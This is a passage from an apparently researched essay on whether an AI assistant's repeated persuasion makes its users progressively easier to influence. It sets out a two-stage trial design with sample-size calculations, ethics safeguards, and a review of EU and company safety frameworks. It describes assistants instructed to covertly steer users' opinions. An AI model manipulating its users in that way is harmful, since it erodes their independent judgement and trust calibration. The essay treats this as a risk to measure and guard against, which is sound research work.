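A more recent set of five experiments, by Xiaoyu Zhou and colleagues, tested headlines that began with words such as "Shocking!" *Shocking headlines spark initial doubt but eventually build belief* (Petrova, 2025) reports that Chinese participants at first believed these headlines less than the same ones without the opening word. When they rated the headlines again after two weeks, or after 54 days in one experiment, their belief had risen. In the 54-day experiment, the researchers had removed the sensational word before the second rating, so people may have been responding to the more sober wording. But in another experiment, belief rose even among people the researchers reminded of the original wording.

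This result conflicts with the older research, in which the sleeper effect disappeared when experimenters reminded people of the distrusted source. If the newer result also holds for chatbots, telling the woman in June that her opinion came from an AI that was trying to persuade her might not change it much.

### When the source outlasts the argument

The classic sleeper effect involves distrusted sources, but most people don't distrust their AI assistant. *How people can become persuaded by weak messages presented by credible communicators* (Albarracín, Kumkale and Poyner-Del Vento, 2017) reports a version that applies to trusted sources. In the first of three experiments, 215 students read two advertisements for an invented campus political party, one about the party's policies and the other about its candidates. Some students saw credible candidates with weak policies, such as cameras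 that would show the line at the registrar's office. Others saw candidates who weren't credible but had strong policies, such as financial support for students with good grades.

After the students gave their first opinions, the researchers asked them questions about either the policies or the candidates. About 45 minutes later, students who had focused on the credible candidates had become more favorable to the party with the weak policies. Students who had focused on the strong policies had become more favorable to the party with the poor candidates. The same pattern appeared in the third experiment, which used a different topic and a two-week delay. People seem to rebuild an opinion from what they remember best.

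The assistant's weak arguments could therefore persuade the woman later if she trusts it. She might see in March that its arguments for the charge are weak, but by June remember only that the assistant supported it. This would be most likely if she thinks more about the assistant than about what it says, as people attached to a chatbot may do.

### From forgetting to trusting

A sleeper effect involves only one persuasion attempt, so it isn't compounding. The woman's support for the charge could grow between March and June with no further argument, yet an argument about the school merger may move her no further than it would have before. In the simple model, the decay rate would be negative for a few weeks while g stayed at zero. Researchers could use a probe to distinguish a sleeper effect from compounding.

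Forgetting where an opinion came from might still help influence compound. *The Trajectory of Truth*, which examines why people are more likely to believe statements they have heard before, describes one explanation in which people remember a statement but forget where they heard it, and then credit it to a better source. (Rival explanations, based on how easily or recently a statement comes to mind, predict that the effect shrinks with time.) If the woman thinks she read about the benefits of congestion charges in a newspaper, or worked them out for herself, the assistant will seem to confirm something she already had good reason to believe. She will then trust the assistant more because it agrees with her.

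This link is an inference from two separate lines of research, and no experiment has tested it. Olsson's model gives an idea of its size for someone who starts undecided and hears the same argument twice from an assistant. Her trust stays at 0.67 if she recognizes the repetition, but rises to 0.70 if she has forgotten where she first heard the argument, because the second time then looks like agreement. With the higher trust, a claim on a new topic would move her by 20 percentage points instead of 17.

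That calculation assumes her new belief hasn't faded. If it fades by 16% a week, only a tenth of the shift is left after three months, and the second argument raises her trust by less than half a point. So the link would work best while she has forgotten the source but still holds the belief. It isn't clear how long that period lasts or whether it happens at all. In the Waterloo thesis, people who remembered the AI conversation vividly changed their attitudes more, while accurate memory of the argument made no difference. This suggests that lasting influence doesn't depend on forgetting the AI, although people may remember a conversation better because it changed their mind.

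### Trust and habit after the opinion has faded

A person could remain easier to influence after the opinion itself has faded. The woman might oppose the charge again by June but still trust the assistant more because of the March conversation, or still ask it before she asks her sister. Persuasion could then compound however quickly her opinion faded.

In the simple model, repeated attempts raise her susceptibility until it levels off at

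s / (1 − g/d),

as long as g is smaller than d. The d is there because the opinion carries the extra susceptibility, so both fade together. If trust carries it instead, the formula is the same except that the rate at which trust fades takes the place of d. With weekly attempts and g at 0.02, an opinion that fades by 16% a week would make her at most 14% easier to persuade. If the carrier were trust that faded by 4% a week, she would become twice as easy to persuade, and with g above 0.04 there would be no limit. The 4% is invented, because nobody has measured how fast such trust fades.

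The limited evidence is mixed. In Freedman and Fraser's study, homeowners who had agreed to a small request were more willing to accept a billboard about two weeks later, so a single concession can have a lasting effect on how someone responds to the next request. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, however, a single conversation produced no detectable increase in people's wish for AI companionship a month later.

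Habit may last longer than trust or opinion, because people renew it each time they use the assistant. The woman might not think about congestion charges for weeks, but she asks the assistant something every day. This daily use could keep her trust from fading. It could also make it hard to tell whether the March conversation contributed anything, because everyday use can raise trust by itself.

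## How a long-running study could detect compounding

To find out what the March conversation added, researchers would have to compare the woman with someone who had used the same assistant just as often but heard no arguments from it. They would then have to try to persuade both people of something new.

Detecting compounding takes two rounds of random assignment. In the first, half of the participants get an assistant instructed to change their minds, and half get the same assistant without that instruction. After about eight weeks, the researchers randomly divide each half again. Some people get a probe, which is an openly persuasive conversation on a topic the assistant has never raised, and the others get a placebo chat about a topic such as autumn. Everyone rates their views on the new topic before and after the conversation.

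Compounding is the extra effect of the probe on people the assistant had influenced earlier. Average support for the school merger at the end, on a scale from 0 to 100, might look like this (the numbers are invented).

| Assistant during the eight weeks | After the probe | After the placebo chat | Effect of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influencing | 64 | 52 | 12 |
| Unmodified | 60 | 50 | 10 |

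Earlier influence made the probe 2 points, or a fifth, more effective. The placebo column shows that even without a probe, support for the merger was 2 points higher in the influenced group, perhaps because arguments for the congestion charge had made them friendlier to official plans in general. Comparing only the final answers of the two groups that had the probe would include this difference and suggest a gain of 4 points.

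### What each group is for

Akbulut and colleagues found an effect of familiarity with every version of their chatbot. Having half the participants use the unmodified assistant for the same eight weeks removes this effect from the comparison, because it occurs in both halves.

However, the trial can't detect the effect of familiarity. If eight weeks of ordinary use made everyone twice as easy to persuade, the probe would work twice as well in both rows of the table, and comparing the rows wouldn't reveal the increase. To detect it, researchers could add a group that uses no assistant until the day of the probe. Kirk and colleagues did something similar by running a separate trial of people who had only one conversation.

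Testing people on a new topic keeps their old opinions, and any doubts left by the earlier conversations, from affecting the result. Researchers could also draw each person's topic at random from a pool of about ten, so that the result wouldn't depend on the quality of the arguments for a single topic, such as a school merger.

Compounding can only occur if the assistant changes people's minds during the eight weeks. In the field experiment by Velez and colleagues, only 44% of the covert group ever heard the assistant argue its assigned side. A trial of compounding would work better if it assigned one persuasive conversation a week. In a second persuasion group, the assistant could argue its side covertly, since open persuasion may put people on guard.

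The study could also separate the effect of being persuaded from the effect of merely hearing arguments. Another group could have the same number of conversations, but with weak arguments that change few minds. If this group became just as easy to persuade as the group that heard strong arguments, being persuaded wouldn't be the cause.

### How many people it would take

The overt conversation in the field experiment moved people by 0.36 SD. If earlier influence makes a conversation like that a fifth more effective, the study has to detect a difference of 0.072 SD, about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale.

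The number of people needed depends on how much their answers vary for other reasons. Researchers can remove most of that variation by adjusting for people's earlier answers. Velez and colleagues compared 510 people who had the overt conversation with 896 who had the placebo chat, and their estimate had a standard error (its typical error due to chance) of 0.027 SD. This implies that about 24% of the variance remained after accounting for earlier answers.

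Rounding up to 0.25, the average of a group of n people has a variance of 0.25/n. The estimate of compounding combines four such averages, one from each cell of the design, and their variances add up to 1/n. Its standard error is therefore 1/√n. To have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result in a two-sided test at the 5% level, the true effect must be about 2.8 standard errors, so

n = (2.8 / 0.072)² ≈ 1,510.

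The study would need about 1,510 people in each of the four cells, or 6,000 in total.

A smaller version of the study leaves out the placebo chats and compares how far opinions moved during the probe in the other two groups. Comparing two averages instead of four halves the variance of the estimate, so each group needs about 760 people, or about 1,500 in total. This version assumes that both groups would drift equally between the two ratings if nobody tried to persuade them, which the placebo groups would have tested. The assumption could fail because people who have spent eight weeks being argued with may have guessed what the researchers hope to find, or may have stopped answering carefully.

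The required numbers change quickly with the size of the effect.

| Extra effect of the probe | In SD | People per cell, four cells | People per cell, two probed cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128% | 0.461 | 40 | 20 |
| 32% | 0.115 | 590 | 300 |
| 20% | 0.072 | 1,510 | 760 |
| 11% | 0.040 | 5,000 | 2,500 |

In the top row, people hear one argument a week and their opinions fade by 16% between arguments. Runaway compounding then requires an amplification rate, g, of at least 0.16. At g = 0.16, the ninth argument would be 2.28 times as effective as the first, and a study with 40 people per cell could detect that. The second row assumes instead that trust carries the effect from one argument to the next and fades by 4% a week, which is an invented figure. A g of 0.04 is then enough for runaway compounding, and the ninth argument would be 32% more effective than the first.

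A fairly small study could therefore rule out the most alarming possibility. Detecting milder compounding, such as the 11% in the illustration with Oppenheimer and *Pravda*, would take thousands of people. These figures are based on the assumption that each weekly conversation is as strong as the probe and that the added susceptibility carries over fully to new topics.

Some people will drop out. In the field experiment, 81% of each group answered the final survey. At that rate, the four-cell study would have to start with about 1,870 people per cell, or nearly 7,500 in total, and the two-cell version with about 1,870 across both cells. Kirk and colleagues kept 89% of their participants for four weeks. In the Talk2AI study by Carrillo and colleagues, only 814 of the 2,545 people invited completed all four conversations, though some of the others may never have started.

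Recruiting participants could be harder than the statistical analysis. Velez and colleagues emailed almost five million voters to get 3,160 participants, so getting 7,500 at the same rate would take nearly 12 million emails. They paid participants $4 for each active week, $2 for each weekly survey and $10 for the final one. At those rates, paying 7,500 people would cost up to $420,000 over eight weeks, plus the cost of running the assistant.

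The calculation also depends on some less obvious assumptions:

- The variance of 0.25 comes from a study that had asked people about the same policy many times. With a new topic and only one earlier rating, it could easily be 0.5, which would double the numbers. Researchers could ask about all the possible probe topics several times beforehand, hidden among other questions.
- Everyone in the influencing group has to receive the influence. If only 44% did, and only they became easier to persuade, the average gain would shrink from 0.072 to 0.032 SD and each cell would need about 7,800 people.
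- The effect has to point the same way for most people. Olsson's model predicts that persuasion makes undecided people easier to persuade and strong opponents harder. If half the sample gained 0.072 SD and the other half lost as much, the overall result would be zero however many people took part. The difference between the halves would be 0.144 SD, though, and the original 1,510 per cell would be enough to detect it, provided the researchers had planned to look.

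The study by Velez and colleagues had most of what it needed to detect compounding. If they had given the overt conversation to half of their covert group, they could have detected an increase of about 30% or more in that conversation's effect. But both phases were about universal basic income, so they couldn't have told whether people had become easier to persuade in general.

### What to measure besides opinions

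People can report a new opinion to please the researchers, and they can become more dependent on an assistant without reporting any change. Behavior is harder to fake, and a study could use Jones and colleagues' existing test of reliance on an adviser's wrong answers. The most useful questions are those where people have an answer of their own but aren't certain of it, and these take some work to find. In a preliminary study with 90 students, accuracy averaged 47% across the 30 questions but ranged from 19% to 88% on individual questions.

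The adviser should sometimes be right, because otherwise someone who rejects all advice would look the same as someone who rejects only wrong advice. The key measure of trust calibration is the gap between how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. Studying reliance also requires fewer participants than studying opinion. To detect a rise from 48% to 58% in the share of people who accept a wrong answer, researchers would need about 390 people in each of two groups.

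Researchers could measure checking by giving people a claim from the assistant and a link to its source document, and making the document take a while to load. The longest wait a person accepts is a better measure than whether they check, because nearly everyone will check a claim if it takes two seconds and few will if it takes five minutes. Some of the claims have to be false, since it would be sensible to stop checking an assistant that was always right. Mistakes also have to cost people part of their bonus, so that checking is worth the trouble.

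The study should also measure source preference through a real choice. Each person could get a paid question to answer and a single request for help, which they could use on the assistant, another AI system, a human expert or a newspaper article. Whether the woman asks the assistant or a person is a better indication of her sister's chances of influencing her than how she rates either.

After the probe, the researchers could have participants told that one of the assistant's claims was false, then measure how far their opinions moved back. Nobody knows whether the corrections that worked in the conspiracy experiments would work as well after eight weeks of influence. Half the corrections could come from the assistant and half from a person. If only the assistant's corrections worked, that would be more worrying than persuasiveness alone.

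Finally, the researchers should run a second probe a month later, on another new topic, to help show whether the effect persists through changed opinions or through trust. Half of the extra susceptibility should remain after four weeks if it depends on opinion that fades by 16% a week, compared with 85% if it depends on trust that fades by 4% a week. Unless compounding is strong, telling these apart would take far more people than detecting the effect.

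With this many outcomes, some would look significant by chance, so the researchers would need to name one as the main test before seeing any data. The effect of the probe is the natural choice.

### Which route carried the effect

If the influenced group turned out to be easier to persuade, the next step would be to find out who could persuade them. The probe could come from the same assistant, an AI system they hadn't used before, or a human.

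| Who benefits from the earlier influence | Likely route |
|---|---|
| Only the same assistant | Trust in that assistant, or attachment to it |
| The same assistant and the other AI | Trust in AI generally, or a habit of not arguing with machines |
| Both AI systems and the human | Weaker checking, or a new self-image as someone who changes her mind |

The first pattern fits the view that belief and trust raise each other. The last pattern fits both the dependence view's account of checking and Freedman and Fraser's idea about self-image. Researchers could use the measures of checking to distinguish between these two explanations.

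The influenced group might also become easier for the assistant to persuade and harder for the human. That would suggest they were moving toward trusting only the assistant. An average over all three persuaders could hide this shift completely.

This comparison needs more participants because humans are weaker persuaders than AI. In the experiments by Hackenburg and his co-authors, human persuaders moved people a little over half as far as AI did. A fifth of that smaller effect is about 0.04 SD, and detecting it would take roughly 4,700 people per cell. Researchers could instead use the same AI-written arguments for everyone and vary only who participants think they are talking to, as Tomaino did. This keeps the arguments equally strong, but it tests beliefs about the source and leaves out whatever a real person does differently. It also adds a deception that the researchers would have to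 explain afterward.

To test whether the extra effect is larger with the same assistant than with an unfamiliar one, researchers need an influenced and an uninfluenced group for each assistant. This again makes four cells and requires no additional placebo chats. Each cell needs about 1,510 people if the extra effect disappears entirely with the unfamiliar assistant.

Each participant could receive all three probes, each on a different topic, so the study would need far fewer people. But the first probe might change how people respond to the second, which is the effect under study. If the researchers randomized the order, they could still base the main result on each participant's first probe and treat the other two as extra evidence.

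### False signals

Suppose the influencing assistant makes nobody easier to persuade but annoys wary users enough that some leave. Say the probe moves the trusting half of participants by 0.50 SD and the wary half by 0.22 SD, for an average of 0.36 SD. If two in five of the wary users quit the influencing assistant and everyone else stays, the average among its remaining users rises to 0.395 SD. That increase of about 10% looks like compounding, even though nobody has become easier to persuade.

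The best protection against selective dropout is to give the probe to everyone, including people who stopped using the assistant in the second week, and to pay them well enough to come back. Equal dropout rates aren't sufficient, because the influencing group could lose wary people while the other group lost the same number of busy ones. Velez and colleagues tested whether the relationship between 20 characteristics measured beforehand and who responded differed between groups, and found no sign that it did. They could check only the characteristics they had measured.

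The study should also report how many users leave as one of its results. If persuasion made those who stayed 20% easier to persuade but drove away half of all users, a company would lose influence overall. Its influence would still have compounded for the people who stayed, who might have the fewest other people to ask.

Stable differences between people can't bias the comparison between randomly assigned groups, but they can bias comparisons within one group. If the influenced participants who moved most in the first weeks also moved most in response to the probe, that wouldn't show compounding, because the same pattern would appear if some people had been easier to influence from the start and never changed.

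A better way to study the effect of more influence is to assign how much each person receives. During the eight weeks, some people could have two persuasive conversations, others four and others eight, with neutral conversations making up the difference. If persuasion compounds, the effect of the probe should rise with the number of persuasive conversations assigned. The shape of that rise would also give the first real estimate of g.

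A study could miss compounding if its probes already persuade most people, because their success rates would have little room to rise. An increase in the odds that would take a probe's success rate from 50% to 60% would take it from 90% to only 93%. Jones and colleagues ran into this problem and switched to questions on which people were very confident. In a trial of compounding, the researchers could first test candidate probes on other people and keep the probes that have moderate effects.

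A ceiling can also make compounding appear where there is none, if it affects only one group. For example, if the unmodified group started closer to the end of the scale on the new topic, its members would have less room to move. Random assignment makes a large difference in starting positions unlikely, and arguing for the side each person initially opposes leaves most people plenty of room to move.

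### Chat logs and simulated users

Even without a trial, a company with a billion users could use its logs to measure how often political topics come up, whether people still open the sources an assistant cites, and whether they ask more or fewer questions after it has changed their minds. Velez and colleagues used logs to find that openings for persuasion were rare. They also suggest that outsiders could catch covert persuasion by regularly sending an assistant the same questions and checking for slanted answers.

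But logs don't record what people think but don't type. A woman who stops objecting may have become easier to persuade, or she may have decided that arguing with a machine is pointless. Logs also leave out what she discusses afterward with other people, such as her sister. And in ordinary use, people who talk about politics more receive more persuasion, so comparing them with everyone else runs into Heckman's problem.

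A company's logs become much more useful if it randomly assigns users to different versions of its assistant. Suppose it gave a random tenth of users a more opinionated version for two months, then gave everyone the same version. If the groups later responded differently to the assistant's suggestions, that would be evidence of a lasting effect. This evidence would be weaker than a survey about attitudes, and users who hadn't agreed to take part would have good reason to object.

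Simulations are good for testing the assistant itself. In an analysis they hadn't planned in advance, Velez and colleagues ran 60 simulated exchanges with each of their two models, which argued the assigned side in 45 and 53 of them. Before the eight weeks began, they had also replayed 100 real opening messages to see how often the assistant would bring up universal basic income. It did so in 30% of conversations when arguing for the policy and 23% when arguing against it. In actual use, it mentioned the policy in about 3.4% of conversations, so the test was a poor guide to how often the topic would come up. Part of the gap may arise because the replayed messages came from participants doing assigned tasks, which included looking up economic data.

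Simulating the users as well is riskier. A language model playing a voter can become more trusting each week because of its instructions, as in the simulation by Qiu and his co-authors, or because of patterns in its training text. Simulated participants are still useful for rehearsing the analysis. Researchers could build in a g of 0.04, let some wary users drop out, and check whether their methods recover that value. If the results show compounding when they set g to zero, they can fix the analysis before any real person takes part.

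### Protecting the participants

Most persuasion experiments risk leaving participants with a false belief, which the researchers can correct. A study of compounding also risks leaving participants easier for other people to persuade on other topics, and there is no standard way to correct that.

Getting consent is awkward because telling people about the persuasion may weaken it, as warnings did in Orchinik and Rand's study. Velez and colleagues told people when they signed up that they might encounter persuasive information, but didn't name the topic. Jones and colleagues said in their consent form that the study involved some deception and promised a full explanation at the end. Both approaches let people refuse. Since all groups would read the same form, the comparison between them would still be fair, although the effects might be smaller than in ordinary life.

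The study should use topics on which changing someone's mind does little harm, which rules out elections, vaccines and whether to leave a partner. But participants also need to care about the topic, because otherwise they have no resistance to lose. Invented local disputes, such as whether a fictional town should merge two schools, are a reasonable compromise, since people can become quite attached to a position without having to live with the result.

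Some problems show up only when participants start talking to the chatbot. Akbulut and colleagues ran a two-day pilot with 119 people and found that their chatbot sometimes heightened the emotion in a conversation, so they rewrote its instructions for every group. In their side experiment on social media, Velez and colleagues told the assistant to drop its arguments if a user seemed distressed. They also received instant alerts about sensitive conversations and could step in.

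After the study, researchers should tell all participants which group they were in, which arguments they heard and which claims were false. Akbulut and colleagues explained their study even to people who had dropped out, and let participants have their data permanently deleted. In a study of compounding, the explanation should also cover susceptibility. Participants could see how far the probe had moved them, practice finding flaws in its arguments, and then face one more persuasion attempt a few weeks later. If the influenced group was still easier to persuade, the researchers should offer that group more help.

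Researchers should set the stopping rules before the study begins. A participant should leave the influencing group if they show distress or start acting on the assistant's advice in a harmful way. The sample size calculation supports starting the trial with a small first wave. With 100 people per cell, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting an increase of about 78% in the probe's effect, an increase well below the runaway case. Finding an increase that large would answer the study's question, so researchers would have no reason to expose thousands more people.

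Checking the results repeatedly raises the risk of a false alarm. If there were no effect, five checks, each with the usual 5% threshold, would produce a false alarm about 14% of the time. The early checks therefore need a stricter threshold, and someone independent should do the checking, because the researchers may be hoping for a result.

### What companies and regulators require

Companies' safety frameworks and the European Union's rules mostly treat manipulation as something a model can do rather than something that builds up in a user. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) describes how developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models can meet their legal duties. Under the code, developers must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. The code is voluntary because companies may show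 in other ways that they comply with the law, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The rules took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission is due to start enforcing them a year later.

The code requires model evaluations to use methods that are at least state of the art. Its examples include question sets, attempts to provoke bad behavior, simulations, and studies of how much a model helps people do something. It doesn't list tests of repeated exposure, either among these examples or among its ways to monitor a model after release, which range from user feedback to support for independent research. The code does list "compounding or cascading" as a feature of systemic risks, but there the phrase means that one risk triggers others.

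The European Partnership for Democracy (2025) welcomed the code's attention to democratic processes but found the language too abstract to act on. It wanted the code to name concrete threats, such as personalized political ads and fake election content. Those threats come from outsiders who use AI to reach voters, which is a different problem from an assistant that might slowly become harder for its own user to resist.

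Google DeepMind comes closest to covering that problem. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a threshold for models that can substantially change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations "over the course of interactions with the model". That wording could include weeks of use, but the framework doesn't specify a test that long, and Google DeepMind calls the threshold exploratory. Google DeepMind (2026) also outlines an experiment in a description of its research on manipulation. Researchers measure people's attitudes, randomly assign them to an AI that steers them or to a comparison without AI, and then measure attitudes and behavior again. This is the usual design, with a single round of influence. Repeating the last two steps on a new topic would make it close to a test of compounding.

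Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI no longer considered mass manipulation a critical risk. The Future of Life Institute (2025) later listed the dangers the company was tracking as biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. But OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and EU rules, includes harmful manipulation. The company says its approach is still exploratory and that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

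That has some merit, because a test before release can't last as long as people will use the model. Whether monitoring would catch compounding depends on what the company looks for. OpenAI's examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns, which leave traces such as linked accounts and repeated messages. Those traces wouldn't appear if a million people each checked the assistant's claims a little less than they did the year before. Without a comparison group, the company would also struggle to tell whether its assistant had caused the change.

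Anthropic published a compliance framework in December 2025 that also covers harmful manipulation, so the companies are at least assessing the risk. The EU code could push them toward longer tests without any change in its wording, because it defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, beyond existing best practice. If a few trials of repeated exposure succeeded, developers might find it hard to argue that testing a single conversation was still enough.

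The code could also help outsiders run such a trial. Developers who follow it promise to give enough independent evaluators free access to a model, including the versions with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed. Researchers would need one of those versions to build an influencing assistant. The developer also cannot delay publication for more than 30 business days after learning of the findings, unless publishing them would materially increase the risk.
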